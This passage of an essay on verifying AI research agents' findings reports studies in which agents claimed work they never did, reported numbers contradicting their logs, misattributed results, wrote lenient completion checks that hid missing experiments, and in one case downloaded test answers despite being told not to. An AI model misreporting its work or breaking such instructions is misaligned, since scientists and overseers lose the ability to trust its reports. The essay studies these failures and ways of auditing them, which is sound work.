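The same study shows how an analysis can go wrong without a field's assumptions. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance, a peak in the strength of a reaction, that does not exist. A physicist would have rejected it at once. Across all the problems, the better-fitting model was also the more scientifically valid one only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

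Hiding names also removes the clues that an agent needs to recognise a coding convention. A zero is obviously a code rather than a measurement in a column called "heart rate", but it looks like an ordinary low number if the column is called "Variable 12". A sensible compromise is to give the agent full notes on how people collected and coded the data, run it once with the names of genes or drugs and once without, and ask a specialist to look first at the leads that appear in only one run.

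## Whether the report matches the analysis, and how leads are checked

A specialist who takes up a lead usually starts from the agent's written report. The finding in that report may be false, because it is a fluke or an artefact, or the agent may not have done the analysis it described. Either problem can occur without the other. An agent could make up a correlation that happens to exist, or it could run exactly the analysis it described and still report a false finding because a sensor was faulty.

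A mismatch between the report and the analysis is the easier problem to look for, because the code, logs and result files needed to check the report are all on the computer the agent used.

### Claims of work the agent never did

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, compared agents' papers with the code and logs behind them. Ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, in subjects from plasma physics to quantum computing. They listed the conditions each follow-up would have to meet, and the agents saw these conditions before starting. Nine agents each wrote one paper on each of the 15 problems, with no time limit. GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times, along with its code and logs.

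No paper met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covers anything that would make a paper untrustworthy whatever its results. Ninety papers did not match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

A paper fails the integrity check if it fails a single item. GPT-6 Astra's papers passed 98 percent of the individual items, but only 11 of its 15 papers passed the check. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers passed, as did four of Claude Opus 5.5's. No papers from the other six agents, including Claude Opus 5, passed.

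Astra was both the judge and the best performer, so it may have favoured its own papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Opus also rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest by a wide margin, so favouritism probably doesn't explain Astra's lead. But Opus passed 12 of the 30 papers and Astra passed six, so the figure of 114 depends partly on the judge.

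Outright faking was rare, with only two papers presenting hard-coded numbers as computed results. One paper made a more typical error, claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a completion check that took its list of experiments from the script instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete when four planned experiments were missing.

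The tasks were to write whole papers, many based on simulations. Finding a lead in an existing table involves far fewer steps that an agent could misreport, so the failure rate could be quite different.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 individual numbers from 18 of the papers against the agents' files. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. The files supported 158 of the rest and did not support 53. Forty-seven of those 53 did appear in the files, but as the value of something else. One paper gave 0.9992 as the result of its new method, but the files recorded it as the result of the older method used for comparison. Another reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as an error rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is a major problem and that numbers with no source at all are the minority.

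The split between 47 and six is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The agents had written so many numbers to their files that when Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered reported values slightly, so that they were certain to be wrong, 88 percent still matched a number in the files. Most invented numbers would therefore also count as misattributed, at about the rate found here (47 of 53, or 89 percent). The two examples above are probably too specific to be coincidences, but some others could be. For instance, the only match for one reported factor of 1.57 was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

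### Tracing a number to its source

Searching the files for a reported value is therefore almost useless as a test, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks what the value describes:

1. It extracts each number from the paper, with the words around it or, in a table, the row and column labels.
2. It looks for the same value, after rounding, in the result files. It ignores the agent's own prose and code.
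3. It scores how well the words around the number match the label on each value it finds.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten nearby numbers as decoys. For 0.8749, these run from 0.8739 to 0.8759.
5. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

The score is

shared words ÷ √(words in the claim × distinct words in claim and label together).

If a nine-word claim and a four-word label share three words, they have ten distinct words between them, and the score is 3 ÷ √90, or 0.32.

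One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, and the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it.

The program certified 85 numbers, and human annotators agreed with 78 of them. A language model shown the same evidence recognised about twice as many of the supported numbers as the program did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. In the part of the sample reserved for comparing methods, the program and the model agreed on 52 numbers, and 51 of those were right.

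The program certifies only about a quarter of the numbers in a paper, but most of the rest do have a source. An uncertified number is therefore worth checking, but it is not a sign of misconduct. Tracing a number to its source also doesn't show that the source is reliable. Every statement in a Kosmos report cites a source, yet experts judged about a fifth of the statements they checked to be wrong.

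### Repeating the analysis

Running an agent's code again can reveal missing files, results that depend on chance, and numbers from a version of the code that the agent didn't save. A fresh agent that writes its own code may also catch a mistake in the original code, unless it makes the same one.

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), researchers at University College London gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data behind a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. The agent only proposed research questions in nine runs, wrote and carried out an analysis plan in another nine, and carried out a plan the researchers had written in a further nine.

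One analysis in the published study included 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan in Claude's chat and coding modes, it included 5,794 in all six runs, because its code left out eyes that fell exactly on a cutoff. Seeing the same number six times would have reassured a reader. The model could recall the published figure when the researchers asked it separately, but it never corrected its own count.

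This mistake did little harm, because the main survival estimates barely changed. Other mistakes did more harm. The most detailed plan ruled out using the number of injections as a variable, but the agent then wrote code that used it. In the published analysis, each five extra letters a patient could read at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43 percent, compared with 33 percent in the agent's analysis. In another run, the agent split the patients' records into 83,088 rows, where the published analysis had 35,949. It then reported that patients who started with better vision kept good vision for a shorter time, which is backwards.

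The written results matched the logs in nearly all the runs, so tracing the reported numbers back to the logs would have missed most of these errors. They came from the code, and the researchers found them by comparing it with a published analysis, which someone exploring new data would not have. In the original runs, the agent never tested the assumptions behind its statistical models. When the researchers asked for such tests, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs, so they are worth asking for.

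Agents also repeat mistakes in ordinary programming. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that submitted a wrong fix in five runs out of five. Their wrong fixes were more alike than those of agents that sometimes succeeded, which suggests that the agent misread the task in the same way each time. Switching to another model may help, but every model tested failed on eight of the tasks.

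Rerunning an analysis can also raise false alarms. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the published immigration study and missed some of its values, mostly because the study's paper did not explain four choices about the data, such as treating an income of 999,996 as "no answer". The study's original script resolved all four, but without it the agents' samples varied by up to about 1,000 respondents. When an agent does the analysis, researchers can save its script every time.

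### Agents that audit other agents

Few scientists have time to read everything an agent writes. DiscoveryAgent (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint after every step of a project, with the instruction, the result and the code at that point. A separate audit agent can search these records. A scientist can ask it why the research agent did something, have it find the evidence for a claim, or rerun an analysis from any earlier point.

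Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a project on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An audit agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 at finding the altered claims, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Without the project's records, the score fell to 0.27. Marking all 50 claims as altered would have scored 0.67, so the auditor could do very little with the report alone.

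The way an agent organises its records also affects whether auditors notice a wrong figure. In a similar test on records from Kosmos, the team raised one figure from 44.3 to 58.7 percent. Three of six auditors missed the change because the summary only pointed to another file that contained the true value.

The team then gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a research paper. Four had the paper and the code, and four also had the audit agent and the full records. Those with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, and the others found 0.25. The claim that audit agents help scientists find 14 times as many errors comes from this test. The totals were 14 errors against one, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The group with the audit agent also had more evidence to search. That group reported 33 problems, but 19 matched no planted error, and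 some of those may have been false alarms.

The audit agent also found that, during a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, the research agent had downloaded the test answers despite an instruction not to. The team went back to a checkpoint from before the download, blocked the relevant websites and reran the later work. They left Kosmos out of the same comparison because it had also retrieved the answers from the internet.

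Queen and colleagues say their scores measure how well auditors find errors in the records, not whether the science is correct. An auditor compares claims with evidence, so a claim that accurately reports a bad measurement will pass. If the auditor and the research agent run on similar models, they may also misread a column in the same way.

### Rules set before the analysis

Some systems limit what an agent can do. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform for brain-imaging data. Before the analysis, the researcher fills in a "commitment card" with the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success. The platform computes a code from the card's contents, so any later change can be detected. Before each tool runs, the platform checks that tool's listed conditions, such as the inputs it needs. After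 the analysis, a review step labels the claim accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred.

Chen and colleagues gave seven models 60 requests each. The models' first choice of tool was right 23.3 percent of the time without the platform and 93.6 percent of the time with it. This gain is in choosing a tool, which comes before any analysis. The models without the platform also lacked its catalogue of tools, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the catalogue and the answer key may share vocabulary because a co-author helped write the key. In a separate test, the share of answers supported by evidence that a reader could locate rose from 4.6 to 22 percent, so most still failed.

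The platform also runs many versions of an analysis. One hypothesis was that people with schizophrenia differ from others more in the connections between brain networks than in the connections within them. It held in all 12 comparisons that used two common measures of correlation and in none of the 12 that used two other measures, so the result depended on the choice of measure. The review step labelled the claim "qualified".

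At first the agent reported nearly universal support for this hypothesis, because it counted every significant difference as support, even those in the wrong direction. The automated review missed the error, and a person found it by reading the code and plotting the results. The team then added a rule that checks the direction. Such rules catch only the mistakes that people have thought of, and people often think of a mistake only after it has happened.

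*Fail Loudly* (2026) reports a similar limit for checks that run during an analysis. Across 1,054 data-analysis tasks, the checks reduced the number of wrong answers delivered without warning from 405 to 289. This is a useful improvement, but it still leaves such errors in more than a quarter of the tasks.

### A lead that passes every check

Take the lake sensor whose oxygen readings jumped by 0.5 milligrams per litre when a technician recalibrated it. If an agent reported the jump as a change in the lake, the lead would pass every one of these checks:

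- The figure of 0.5 traces to a result file with the right label.
- Every rerun finds the same step, whichever model does it.
- An audit agent confirms that the code does what the report describes.
- The analysis is a permitted one, and the researcher fixed it in advance.
- The m-value and the replay method find nothing unusual, since almost any analysis of these readings would show the step.

Only a new measurement that does not share the sensor's fault, such as a laboratory test of a water sample, can show that the lake did not change. A second telescope provided this kind of check for Bell Burnell's pulses, and stained tissue did so for the cancer team. Chen and colleagues likewise say that checks on a single dataset do not replace independent replication.

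The earlier checks are still worth doing because they are much cheaper than new measurements and can remove leads based on bad code or numbers from the wrong file.

### What scientists want to keep for themselves

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports on interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists about what they would let agents do. Many wanted help with processing large datasets, writing code and keeping records. Besides whether an answer was right, they wanted to know how the agent had reached it, which files it had opened and who would take responsibility for the result.

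Better software can't easily make an agent accountable for its findings. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that scientists have reputations and careers to lose, whereas an agent suffers no consequences for an unreliable answer. A person therefore has to take responsibility for each lead, which is difficult if the agent has worked for weeks and nobody can review all of its work.

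The scientists disagreed about which parts of their work to give to AI. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was happy to automate routine descriptions of methods and results. On the biologist's view, an agent like AutoDiscovery takes over the wrong part of the work. Another biologist, early in their career, limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Such skills matter for checking too, since the people who caught the errors described above could read the code and knew what the data should look like.

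Ai2 calls the study exploratory. The interviewees came from its own network of researchers, and Ai2 makes AutoDiscovery, so the study shows the range of scientists' concerns but not how common each one is.

### When checking is the scarce resource

Leads are now much quicker to produce than to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls this a "validation bottleneck" and says it is getting worse in most disciplines. Automated laboratories may help, but they are expensive and suit only some fields.

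In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output. Google ran the survey and sells AI, so the reported backlog is more credible than the reported time savings.

Some output probably gets no check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they asked it to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests. They may have checked other answers elsewhere, and many requests were too simple to need checking. But an error like the missing 184 eyes would not prompt a follow-up, because nothing in the answer looked wrong.

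Quick checks can shorten the backlog by removing leads that would waste an experiment. Suppose each experiment takes 10 days, and 30 of every 100 leads rest on faulty code. Suppose also that an audit takes an hour per lead, catches 25 of the 30 faulty leads and wrongly rejects five sound ones. Auditing 100 leads would take about 12 working days and remove 30 of them, saving 300 days of experiments. The five sound leads are a real loss, but a small one for a laboratory that could never have tested all 100.

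The benefit depends on how much of the auditing the agents can do. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* describes a "verification time-tax", because an expert has to check the code line by line to find errors like those in the eye study. If that takes a day per lead, auditing 100 leads takes 100 days and reduces the time saved to 200 days.

Codreanu and colleagues also found that the scientists they surveyed leaned towards safer questions. If this is partly because they lack time for checking, that shortage would also discourage them from using agents to look for unexpected patterns, because a scientist with time for only a few experiments may prefer the leads most likely to hold up.
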